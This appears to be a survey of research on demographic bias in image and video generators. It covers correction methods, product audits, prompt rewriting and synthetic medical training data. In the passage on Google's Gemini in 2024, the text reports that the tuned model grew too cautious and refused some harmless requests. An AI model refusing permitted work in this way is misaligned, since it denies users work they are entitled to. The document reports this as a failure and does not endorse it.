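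Each adjustment requires decoding an image, running CLIP on it and calculating a gradient. The method therefore likely uses more compute per image than EquiSteer, which adds little more than one matrix multiplication per layer at each step.

### Switching the attribute partway through

*Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earlier methods of this kind, which starts denoising with one label, such as "man", and finishes with another, such as "woman". The outline of the picture then comes from the first label and the details from the second.

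To find the switching point τ, they record at each step how far apart the two labels would push the image, weighted by the noise level. If Dₜ is this difference, they choose the τ that minimises

‖ Σ(t ≤ τ) Dₜ − Σ(t > τ) Dₜ ‖

so that the steps before and after the switch contribute about equally to the difference between the groups. For a model of Black and White faces with 1,000 steps, the switch came after the first 360. The researchers prove that the images become independent of the group if the two sums are exactly equal, but the algorithm only finds the step where they are closest.

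Switching aims to make generated images independent of group membership, rather than to reach a target share for each group. Choi and colleagues trained a classifier on generated faces to tell Black people from White people, then tested it on real photographs. It was wrong 8.5% of the time when trained on ordinary samples and 54.8% of the time, no better than guessing, when trained on switched ones. On celebrity portraits, a classifier trained on switched images still recognised smiles with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy for gender fell from 93% to 56%. Switching slightly worsened image quality for the Black and White faces, raising FID from 29.5 to 31.1.

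This could be useful for training a classifier that should ignore gender, but it is less suitable for showing people that a minority group exists. If a network can't learn the difference between Black and White faces from the images, the images may not depict either group faithfully. The method produces rare combinations, such as a woman with a moustache or a man in a pink dress, so it might add variety within a group. Choi and colleagues warn that elements that strongly influence the context tend to disappear.

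### Several people in one picture

Suppose a user asks for four pictures, each showing two nurses. A generator could draw two women in two of the pictures and two men in the other two, or one woman and one man in every picture. Both sets contain 50% women, but no picture in the first set shows a mixed team.

Most corrections push everyone in a picture in the same direction. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) steers each person separately. After a few denoising steps, a small network uses the generator's attention maps to locate the people, and the system assigns each person a race and gender at random. For the next six steps, it runs the generator once more for each person, with the encoding shifted toward their assigned group, and applies the resulting change only within that person's outline.

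They used images of two to four people to compare this with *Embedding Arithmetic*, which shifts the encoding for the whole picture. Variety within an image ranges from 0, when everyone is of the same race and gender, to 1, when the people are as mixed as possible. The deviations measure how far the shares among all the people in all the images are from equal, with 0 meaning perfect balance.

| Generator | Correction | Variety within an image | Race deviation | Gender deviation |
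|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | None | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.1 | *Embedding Arithmetic* | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1 | Separate steering | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| SD 3.5 Large | None | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| SD 3.5 Large | *Embedding Arithmetic* | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| SD 3.5 Large | Separate steering | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Shifting the whole picture brought overall racial shares close to equal, but made the people in each picture more alike than they were without correction. Steering each person separately made the pictures much more mixed. If this method assigns groups independently, even perfect steering would score about 0.85 for variety, because two people sometimes get the same group by chance. Its scores are close to that limit.

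The overall balance was less impressive. On FLUX.1, about 75% of the people were still of one gender. With four racial groups, a deviation of 0.30 could mean that one group makes up 47% of the people or only 3%, so the same score can describe very different outcomes for a minority. Opposite skews in different occupations can also cancel out in the overall totals.

In a study, 65 participants judged the separately steered images more diverse than the uncorrected ones 88% of the time and preferred them overall 47% of the time. Steering increased the time to generate a picture of three people from 7.8 to 14.6 seconds. The method also ignores explicit requests, so a user who asks for four male doctors may get women.

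### Changing the model's weights

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, finetune a model to generate groups at target shares. During training, the model generates a batch of images and a classifier estimates each person's group. The method then looks for the smallest change that would bring the batch to the target. If a batch has eight men and two women and the target is an equal split, the method tends to pick the three men who look least clearly male to the classifier. Training changes the model so that the starting noise for those three images produces women instead. Training penalties also help keep the faces realistic and the rest of each image close to the original.

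Shen and colleagues trained with an adjusted gradient, because calculating the exact effect of each weight through all the denoising steps produced enormous gradients and did not work. They got the best compromise between balance and image quality by changing only the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Learning just five artificial "words" to put in front of the prompt reduced gender bias considerably. They report improvements for combinations of race and gender, and for prompts with styles and settings absent from training.

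Concept editing also changes weights, but it directly rewrites those that connect words to image content. Gaintseva and colleagues compared a version of it with fairness fine-tuning and several methods that leave the weights unchanged. One of these, Fair Diffusion (2023), adds a cue such as "male" or "female" when it detects an occupation. The table shows gender results for the same eight occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and image quality for the 30,000 everyday captions.

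| Correction | Changes weights | Average gap from an equal split (points) | CMMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 40.3 | 0.532 |
| Concept editing | yes | 40.0 | 1.240 |
| Fairness fine-tuning | yes | 26.4 | 0.783 |
| Fair Diffusion | no | 16.7 | 0.586 |
| Eunji Kim and colleagues | no | 16.7 | 0.509 |
| EquiSteer | no | 5.1 | 0.519 |

In this comparison, the methods that changed weights did worse on both measures. The researchers had a stake in EquiSteer's success, and the fine-tuned model might do better on prompts closer to its training. But the tests by Dain Kim and colleagues offer some independent support for the poor result for concept editing. In those tests, the technique increased gender imbalance from 0.85 to 0.90, although it reduced racial imbalance from 0.63 to 0.50. Retraining can work better, as LightFair, a 2025 method that refines the text encoder, reached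 0.33 for gender and 0.40 for race in the same tests. Its gender score was close to text embedding steering's 0.26.

Fine-tuning adds no time to each image once training is over, but it gives the user less control. Someone who receives only the retrained model can't restore the old behaviour or choose another target, though a developer who stores the correction as a separate add-on can remove it. Some newer methods fall between the two approaches. *Debias Anything* (2026) trains an adapter that steers a batch toward any chosen proportions and leaves the generator unchanged.

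### How biased text encodings limit balance

If the encoding of "nurse" is almost the same as that of "female nurse", the generator has little information with which to treat the two prompts differently. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, turned this into a theorem. Let e(·) be the encoding of a prompt, T the length of the denoising process and L the most that the network's score can change per unit of change in the encoding. If

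‖e(nurse) − e(female nurse)‖ ≤ ε / (L · √T)

then the probability of any outcome differs between the two prompts by at most ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and "female nurse" always produces a woman. Then "nurse" can produce a man at most 5% of the time, however balanced the training images were.

The theorem applies only when the two encodings are extremely close, as Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't imply that a neutral encoding produces balanced images, and it limits only generators that rely on the encoding alone. EquiSteer adds its own signal after the encoding stage, which may explain how it brought men's share of the nurses to 43% without changing the text encoder.

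The researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and other people to test whether a biased encoding alone can cause a skew. Each category contained equal numbers of women and men, but the encodings came from word vectors in which "nurse" lies closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Women made up 59.6% of the generated nurses, 50.4% of the people and 44.6% of the philosophers.

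These figures come from small samples that two people labelled by hand after discarding many unclear pictures. The 95% interval is about 50% to 69% for the 109 nurses and 36% to 53% for the 130 philosophers. The difference between the two occupations is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single trained model. The effect is far too small to explain the skew in real systems. About 40% of this model's pictures of nurses showed men, compared with under 1% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guidance and unbalanced training images probably matter more.

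A biased encoding can also distort the tests. Many studies use CLIP to score how well an image matches its prompt. Kuchlous and colleagues found that, for the same set of pictures, male medical workers scored 0.02 higher than female ones for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A model that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one, so a correction that worked perfectly could appear to make images match their prompts less well. When they instead compared each image with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and kept the higher score, the results depended much less on the gender ratio.

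Later methods try to repair the encoding. *FairImagen* (2025) projects it into a space with less demographic information, without retraining the generator. In tests with several people per picture, this lowered the racial deviation from 0.615 to 0.385 on SD 3.5 Large but hardly changed it on FLUX.1 (0.748 before and 0.744 after). Like weakening the prompt, removing demographic information doesn't set a target for group shares.

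### Who sets the target

Nizam and Davis's system records which target the user chose, where its figures came from and how closely the images matched it. This record lets others inspect the choice, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to choose, and Nizam and Davis don't claim to know which target is right.

Choosing real-world figures is also a judgement, even though they seem the most neutral option. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis reject arrest statistics because these partly reflect policing, and use equal shares of skin types instead. Yet for doctors and janitors they accept workforce statistics, which partly reflect unequal access to education and jobs. Anyone who is convinced by their argument against arrest statistics needs a reason not to apply it to workforce statistics as well.

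The target for equal shares depends on which groups a study lists. The "equal" share of White people is 20% in EquiSteer, which uses five racial groups, 25% in the study of several people per picture, which uses four, and 33% in text embedding steering, which uses three. None of these lists includes Middle Eastern people, so a model could get a perfect score on any of them without ever depicting that group.

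Target-based prompting lets the person requesting the images change the target later, whereas fine-tuning leaves that to whoever trains the model. Shen and colleagues, for example, trained a version to show 75% young and 25% old people. Letting users choose the target accommodates different purposes, but it also allows misuse. In a stress test, Nizam and Davis asked for 80% Black people in high-status occupations, and 86% of the images showed the darkest skin type. The same control would let a user exclude Black people. A fixed default prevents some of this misuse, but it lets the developer decide for everyone.

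### Whether the underlying bias remains

A correction at generation time leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the original skew returns when the correction is turned off. Nizam and Davis therefore state that their method can't remove a model's underlying bias.

Changing the weights could in principle reduce the imbalance further, but the evidence that it does is weak. In Gaintseva and colleagues' test, women still made up only 17% of the technicians and men only 21% of the nurses after fairness fine-tuning. Rahman and colleagues note that the group shares in debiased models' outputs can also change with the guidance scale. If balance depends on particular prompts and settings, the model has learned a correction for those cases and may have kept the old association elsewhere.

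Another test of a correction is how it affects attributes it does not target. A correction that balances gender could raise or lower the shares for disability or religion. Naming a group may also change clothing, expression or background, which Nizam and Davis call concept bleeding but did not measure. The main results for EquiSteer and text embedding steering give group shares only for attributes that the researchers chose to correct.

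Counting how many images show each group also misses differences in image quality. Dain Kim and colleagues measured how much image quality differed between groups. Text embedding steering reduced this gap from 2.06 to 0.86 for race. For gender, it fell from 1.84 to 1.40, but the uncorrected figure varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. When they made only the early adjustment, the gender gap in quality rose from 1.06 to 5.76, while the group shares hardly moved.

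Correcting group shares may also reduce variety within a group. Rejection sampling keeps the women that a model draws for "a CEO", whereas prompt rewriting replaces them with the women the model draws for "a female CEO", who may look more stereotyped. EquiSteer adds the same "female" direction to every image of a woman. In the *KG-FairDiff* comparison, KG-FairDiff balanced the groups much better than MinorityPrompt did, but it lowered a measure of variety within groups for five of the seven ways of grouping people, while MinorityPrompt raised that measure for all seven.

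## Audits of deployed systems

Auditors of a commercial product can usually change only the prompt, whereas the experiments so far changed the model or its sampler. They send the product many neutral prompts, such as "a doctor", label the people in the outputs, and compare each group's share with a target. This measures what users receive, including the effect of any correction the company applies. Auditors can seldom explain the result, because companies rarely publish their training data, sampling settings or corrections.

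In 2023, teams led by Federico Bianchi and Sasha Luccioni documented gender and racial stereotypes in the first widely used image generators. Audits of newer products still find large skews, though not always in the same direction.

### What products draw for "a person"

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable. Each system generated 400 photorealistic images per prompt, and the classifier DeepFace labelled the faces. The table shows the percentage of women:

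| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| "a person" | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| "an individual" | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| "someone" | 99.5 | 72.5 |
| All four | 93.7 | 29.4 |

Women made up 61.5% of the faces across both systems, a mild skew that describes neither product. GPT Image's average of 29.4% is almost as misleading, because its share of women varies greatly with the wording of the prompt. An auditor who used only the "someone" wording would conclude that GPT Image favours women.

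The two systems were much more alike on race. DeepFace labelled about 96% of the faces from each as White. It labelled no one as Black in Gemini's 1,600 images and 38 people in GPT Image's. A share of 96% is too high under any plausible target for a product with users around the world. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image, and children and old people rarely appeared. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 that also found too many young people, and few women with darker skin.

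Gemini drew darker skin than GPT Image on average, but DeepFace labelled none of the people in Gemini's images as Black. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), Gemini's averages for the four prompts were between about 4 and 5, while GPT Image's stayed near 3.5. DeepFace may have labelled many people with medium skin as White, since its accuracy for race was only 88% in the test described earlier. Balestri also noticed that the women often wore blush, which makes the measured skin tone darker. The exact racial shares are therefore uncertain, but these errors are unlikely to have hidden many Black people.

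Video generators produce similar stereotypes. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), every secretary that OpenAI's Sora generated was a woman, and most doctors and chief executives were men. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), Sun, Saxon and colleagues made 3,660 short videos with Sora and used CLIP to measure whether the videos for an occupation were more similar to videos of men or of women, and of White or Black people. Across 17 occupations, these measures correlated with the actual shares of men (0.93) and White people (0.83) in each occupation's workforce.

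A high correlation means that Sora ranks occupations in roughly the right order, but the shares can still be wrong. A generator that drew 95% men for an occupation that is 70% male, and 80% men for one that is half male, could have a high correlation. The measure can also understate a skew. For doctors, engineers and software developers, human judges saw men in more than 27 of 30 videos, but the measured association with men was only small to medium. Sun and colleagues suggest that CLIP was partly responding to work clothes.

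### How products draw people when the prompt names a group

When every prompt names a group, the auditor sets each group's share of the images and can study how the product depicts its members. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) covers 51,300 faces from 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national categories with two sexes and eight occupations, and did not mention looks. Faces from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people scored lowest on all three automated measures of attractiveness, but the highest-scoring group varied by measure.

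The measures might be biased towards White faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. On one measure, White faces outscored Black faces by 0.23 standardised units in photographs and 0.61 in generated images. The gap also widened on the other two measures, from 0.38 to 0.74 and from 0.03 to 0.17. A constant bias towards White faces would affect photographs and generated images equally, so it can't explain why the gap is larger in generated images. This comparison assumes that the measures are no more biased on generated faces than on photographs.

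The same audit shows how an automated measure can exaggerate progress in restoring ordinary-looking faces, which were still missing from Midjourney's output. The software scored Midjourney's faces higher than photographs, but the difference shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. When people rated a sample of the faces on a seven-point scale, the difference grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points.

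Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, studied depictions of disability in 119,680 images from 17 models, including commercial ones from Google and OpenAI. Their 352 prompts placed people with and without disabilities in the same situations, such as reading a book or visiting a museum. They sorted the images into ten clusters and captioned them automatically. "Wheelchair" was among the most common words in the captions of two clusters. The sizes of these two clusters imply that they contained about 80% of the images for "mobility impaired" and 73% of those for "disabled", but only 15% of those for "impaired".

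Old White women appeared 11 times as often in images of "disabled" people as in images from prompts that mentioned no disability, while young White women appeared about a third as often. Part of this skew may be realistic, because disability becomes more common with age, but the audit did not compare the images with the actual ages of disabled people.

Images in the wheelchair clusters also had the highest CLIP scores for matching a prompt about disability, so a developer who used CLIP to select or steer images would tend to favour the stereotype. People with disabilities have objected to such images. In a study described in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), they noted that generated images often showed wheelchair users as sad or lonely, and sometimes made the equipment more visible than the person.

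This audit doesn't measure how often disabled people appear when the prompt doesn't mention disability. A target share would be hard to set because many disabilities are invisible. Lichtenberg and colleagues left out cognitive disabilities for this reason, although these are the most common kind among American adults.

### Female animals in children's stories

In August 2026, news reports said that AI models had almost eliminated female characters from children's stories. The reports were based on *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), which tested six leading language models from 2025. Each model had to continue a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, ..." in up to three sentences. The researchers varied the animal, the place and the temperature, collected 23,800 continuations, and used software to identify the animal's gender from the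 pronouns. The software's average F1 score was 0.95 on 200 continuations that they labelled by hand.

The table also includes 1,327 people who completed a nearly identical line. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out animals without a gender:

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
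| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All models | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 5 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

The widely reported 2% is a share of all the animals, most of which had no gender. Only 5% of the gendered animals were female, so the skew remains. Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. But the people saw only the river version of the line, for which the models' female share was 2.8%, and the ratio for that version is just under five. The people were also readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, and may not be typical.

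The paper doesn't compare the models directly with published books. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Walsh of 300 popular children's books. Most of the 13 most common animals were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time. Cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. In the survey, people made every animal male more often than female, and the models went further than people did. Cats accounted for more than half of the models' 513 female characters, but birds, which are often female in books, had no gender in 96% of the continuations. So the models don't simply reproduce the pattern in popular books, although their training data includes far more than those 300 titles.

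Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender to prevent bias, and that this removed female characters while leaving many male ones. The differences between models don't support this as the main cause of the shortage of female characters. GPT-5.1 and Gemini avoided gender least, yet only 3% of their gendered animals were female. OLMo 3 avoided it most and came closest to the human ratio. Neutral wording can still hide the skew from an auditor who counts only male characters.

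The sampler doesn't seem to be the cause either, since changing the temperature made little difference. The short format may have made gender easier to avoid, because a writer can keep calling a character "the pig" more easily for three sentences than for a whole book.

### Whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates its training data

Auditors can check whether Stable Diffusion copied a skew from its training data or made it worse, because that data came from LAION, a public collection of images with captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four short prompts. They compared these with training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. They defined amplification as

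|G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. For engineers, women made up 10% of the generated images and 25% of the training images, which gives an amplification of 15 points. The average for all occupations was 12.57 points.

However, the test prompts never mentioned gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. People often mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women specified the gender, compared with 30% of those for men. In the engineer example, women made up 40% of the images whose captions mentioned gender but only 10% of the others. A model that had learned the data perfectly should therefore draw about 10% women for "an engineer", as Stable Diffusion did. The model learned to draw the other female engineers in the data in response to "female engineer".

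The apparent amplification shrank as the researchers made the training captions more similar to the prompts:

| Training captions used for the comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions without gender words that are most similar to the prompt | 4.35 |

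Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points. Part of this drop is trivial, because the model nearly always drew the gender a caption specified. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

So roughly two-thirds of the original gap came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. The remainder varied with the wording, from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone to 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" someone. Seshadri and colleagues could not explain this remainder. One possible cause is guidance, which can amplify a skew that a model has learned accurately. It would affect short prompts more than detailed captions, because captions often reveal the person's gender through names or clothing and leave little for guidance to change.

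Later research also finds that the data largely determine the skew, but it doesn't settle how much amplification remains. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people in about 200 million regions of LAION images. For thousands of words such as "sailor", it compared women's share of the matching training images with their share of Stable Diffusion's outputs. The training shares explained about 64% of the variation between words. This doesn't show how much the model amplified the skew, because a model that doubled every skew could still have a perfect correlation. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. Such gaps in the data make it harder to find out whether a model copied or reduced a rare group's share.

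This doesn't change what users get, since someone who asks for an engineer still sees a woman only 10% of the time, but it does change the likely remedy. If the model's outputs match its training data, there is little sampling error to fix, and a correction has to move the outputs away from what the model learned. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble users' prompts. If developers removed the gender words from the captions of female engineers, women would appear in 25% of the images captioned just "engineer". But the model might then become worse at following requests for a female engineer.

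### When the product rewrites the prompt

Many products have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. Users usually can't turn this off, and often can't see the new prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues studied this step in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), using DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, whose programming interfaces reveal the rewritten prompts. They started with 280 English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", then added a place and translated them for 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. This gave 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

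The researchers first measured how much the rewritten prompt changed when the user specified a place. For each scene, they converted the rewritten prompts with and without the place into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated

1 − cos(without place, with place)

A score of 0 means that the outputs for prompts with and without a named country have the same meaning. The average score was lowest for the United States, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and reached 0.47 for Finland with prompts in Finnish. When a prompt names no place, the systems therefore generate a living room close to an American one. Translation may account for part of the difference, since the American prompts and the prompts without a place were both in English.

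Translation can't explain the words the systems added. For Swiss and Nordic places, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts, whatever their subject. The systems added snow and pine trees to prompts about Finland, even those about politics and advertising. They added chalets and fondue for Switzerland, pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses for Mexico.

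To test whether the rewriting affects the pictures, Urman and colleagues took prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, along with GPT-Image's rewrites of them. They ran both versions through SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, two image generators that don't rewrite prompts, with all other settings the same. A vision-language model then described the pictures. Each generator produced pictures from both versions, so its own biases can't explain the differences between the two sets.

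The pictures from rewritten prompts were more stereotyped. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only after rewriting, as did pubs and cobblestones of the United Kingdom. The researchers' measure of how far a place is reduced to a few recurring words rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 on FLUX.2. India was a partial exception because the generators already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

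This is strong evidence that GPT-Image's prompt rewriting can cause stereotyping, but not that rewriting causes most of it. In the three commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished descriptions of a place's pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest presumably came from the image generators or the software that described the pictures. The main causal test covered only one company's rewriting and four English-speaking settings, though a smaller test on Switzerland gave similar results.

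The study measured cultural stereotypes, not the shares of women or racial groups, so it doesn't show whether rewriting prompts makes the people in the pictures more diverse. It does show that a corrected image generator could still produce stereotyped pictures, because the stereotype is already in the prompt. Outsiders may also lose the ability to check for this. The researchers had planned to include a system from xAI, but the company stopped providing access to its rewritten prompts.

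### Corrections that ignore context

Google's Gemini app is the best-known case of a product correction that went wrong. In February 2024, users who asked for historical scenes got people of implausible races. Three weeks after the feature launched, Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, which used its Imagen 2 model, to avoid violent and sexual images and to show a range of people. He wrote that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity.

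Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, identified two failures. The tuning didn't allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped the app from generating images of people and promised to improve the feature and test it extensively before turning it back on. Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked or how engineers would change it, so readers can't tell from his account whether Google had altered the model's weights, the prompts or both.

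One case shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. It does suggest that developers of other corrections should test prompts that imply a demographic attribute without naming it. EquiSteer, described earlier, leaves a prompt alone if it already specifies the attribute. "A Black teacher" names a race, but "the Founding Fathers" implies one only through historical fact, so a check that looks only for demographic words would miss it.

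In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether instructions to show diverse people make images of historical events less accurate. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of 756 groups of participants in such events, with and without a diversity instruction. GPT-4o labelled each group's race or gender from Wikipedia articles, and two people who checked 130 of the labels found about 93% correct. The researchers tried two diversity instructions and report that accuracy fell by 11.03% on average.

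The table shows how accurately the pictures included the right racial groups and left out the others:

| Prompt | DALL-E 3 (%) | Stable Diffusion 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9 | 63.7 |
| First diversity instruction | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| Second diversity instruction | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| First instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6 | not tested |
| Second instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5 | not tested |

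The instructions made the pictures less accurate, but the pictures were often inaccurate without them. Some of the apparent errors may come from the classifier, since mislabelling one face in a crowd is enough to record a racial group that isn't there. DALL-E 3 also rewrites prompts, so its first row may already reflect a correction. The gender results are less reliable because, under one of the instructions, the paper gives identical figures for both generators on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

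Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who took part in a historical event and add that information to the prompt. On DALL-E 3, this more than made up for the accuracy lost to diversity instructions. The method reduces the conflict between diversity and accuracy when the prompt refers to a documented event. It doesn't help with a prompt like "a doctor", which has no single correct answer, so someone still has to choose a target. The test used only historical prompts, so it doesn't measure how often diversity instructions cause errors in everyday use.

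A correction can also shift outputs in the same direction regardless of how skewed they already are. Sun and colleagues added a debiasing instruction to their Sora prompts, and it shifted the videos toward women and Black people for every occupation. The instruction set no target share for any group, so it did not limit how far the videos shifted. It reduced the skew in occupations where Sora had mostly shown men or White people. But it increased the skew among nurses and elementary school teachers, who already looked mostly female. Videos of janitors and postal workers went from leaning slightly toward White people to leaning toward Black people, which strengthened a stereotype about those jobs.

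## Experiments that train other models on generated data

Um and colleagues' remark about fairness concerned medical diagnosis, but the papers on rare-image samplers tested generated training data only on celebrity portraits. Medical researchers use the same experimental design. They train one classifier on real cases and another on those cases plus generated ones, then compare the two on real test cases from each patient group.

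A gain for the worst-served group is evidence that generated data can reduce allocative harm, but it provides hardly any evidence about representational harm because patients never see the generated scans.

The test cases must be new to both the generator and the classifier, because a generator that has seen them can pass information about them to the classifier. Researchers also need separate results for each group, because a gap between groups can shrink when the best-served group does worse. Ideally, some of the test cases come from another hospital, with different patients and equipment.

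### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. In the skin-condition experiment, they started with 16,530 cases from Hawaii and California and kept at most 100 training cases from one sex. A diffusion model then generated equal numbers of images for each sex, keeping the diseases in their original proportions.

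Training on these images raised the classifier's sensitivity to three high-risk conditions, including melanoma, by 27.3% on new American cases and by 63.5% on images from Australia. These are relative gains, so a classifier that had found 40 of 100 Australian cases would find about 65. The gap between the sexes in Australia also shrank by a factor of 7.5. Oversampling, which shows the classifier the rare group's real cases more often, narrowed the gap only slightly.

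The generator was also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, which the ordinary classifiers did not use. The Australian result therefore does not show what would happen at a clinic whose images the generator was not trained on.

The chest X-ray test avoided this problem. Ktena and colleagues trained both models on 201,055 X-rays from one American dataset, CheXpert, and tested the classifier on 17,723 from another. They measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. On the second dataset, the average AUC rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%.

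But this generator received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex or race, so the researchers had not deliberately raised any group's share. The gap still shrank, possibly because synthetic images made the classifier rely less on accidental features of the training data, as the researchers suggest for skin images. A smaller gap therefore does not by itself show that extra minority examples helped.

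Simpler methods can also produce much of the improvement. On slides of lymph-node tissue, synthetic images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy at an unseen hospital by 48.5% over a plain classifier, but by only 3.2% over a classifier trained with colour changes alone.

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, worked on a larger scale. Their generator, RoentGen-v2, learned from about 68,000 chest X-rays taken in Boston and accepts a sex, age and race in the prompt. They used it to produce 565,154 images, then either mixed these with 66,000 real X-rays or trained a classifier on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards. The table shows the AUC for each method, and the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served groups defined by sex and age:

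| Test data | AUC, real only | AUC, mixed | AUC, synthetic first | Gap, real only | Gap, synthetic first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (same Boston hospital) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.295 | 0.315 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 | not tested | not tested |

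Training first on synthetic images improved the AUC on all five datasets, while mixing synthetic and real images made no difference on two of them. The gap between groups shrank on three datasets and grew on PadChest, but many of these changes are small compared with their margins of error. The results for missed disease were more consistent. The difference between the best- and worst-served groups in how often the model wrongly reported "no finding" fell by 19.3% on average.

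Asian women, the group with the fewest real examples, were the only one of eight groups defined by sex and race in the Boston data that did not improve significantly. The small number of test cases may partly explain this, but the generator also failed more often on Asian patients. The researchers requested equal numbers of images for four racial groups and discarded any that a classifier did not recognise as the requested race, sex and age. About 156,000 images passed for each of the other three groups, but only 97,903 passed for Asian patients, who therefore accounted for about 99% of the abandoned requests. Only 2,452 of the real training images showed Asian patients.

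### Whether balance or volume helps

Moroianu and colleagues did not test an equally large synthetic set with the original demographic shares, so their gains could come from the number of images, not the balance. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, made that comparison for COVID-19 on chest CT scans. They sorted patients into ten groups by sex and age, and scored classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

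| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 balanced synthetic images, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real and 40,000 balanced synthetic images, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 balanced synthetic images first, then 585 real ones | 0.81 | 0.52 |

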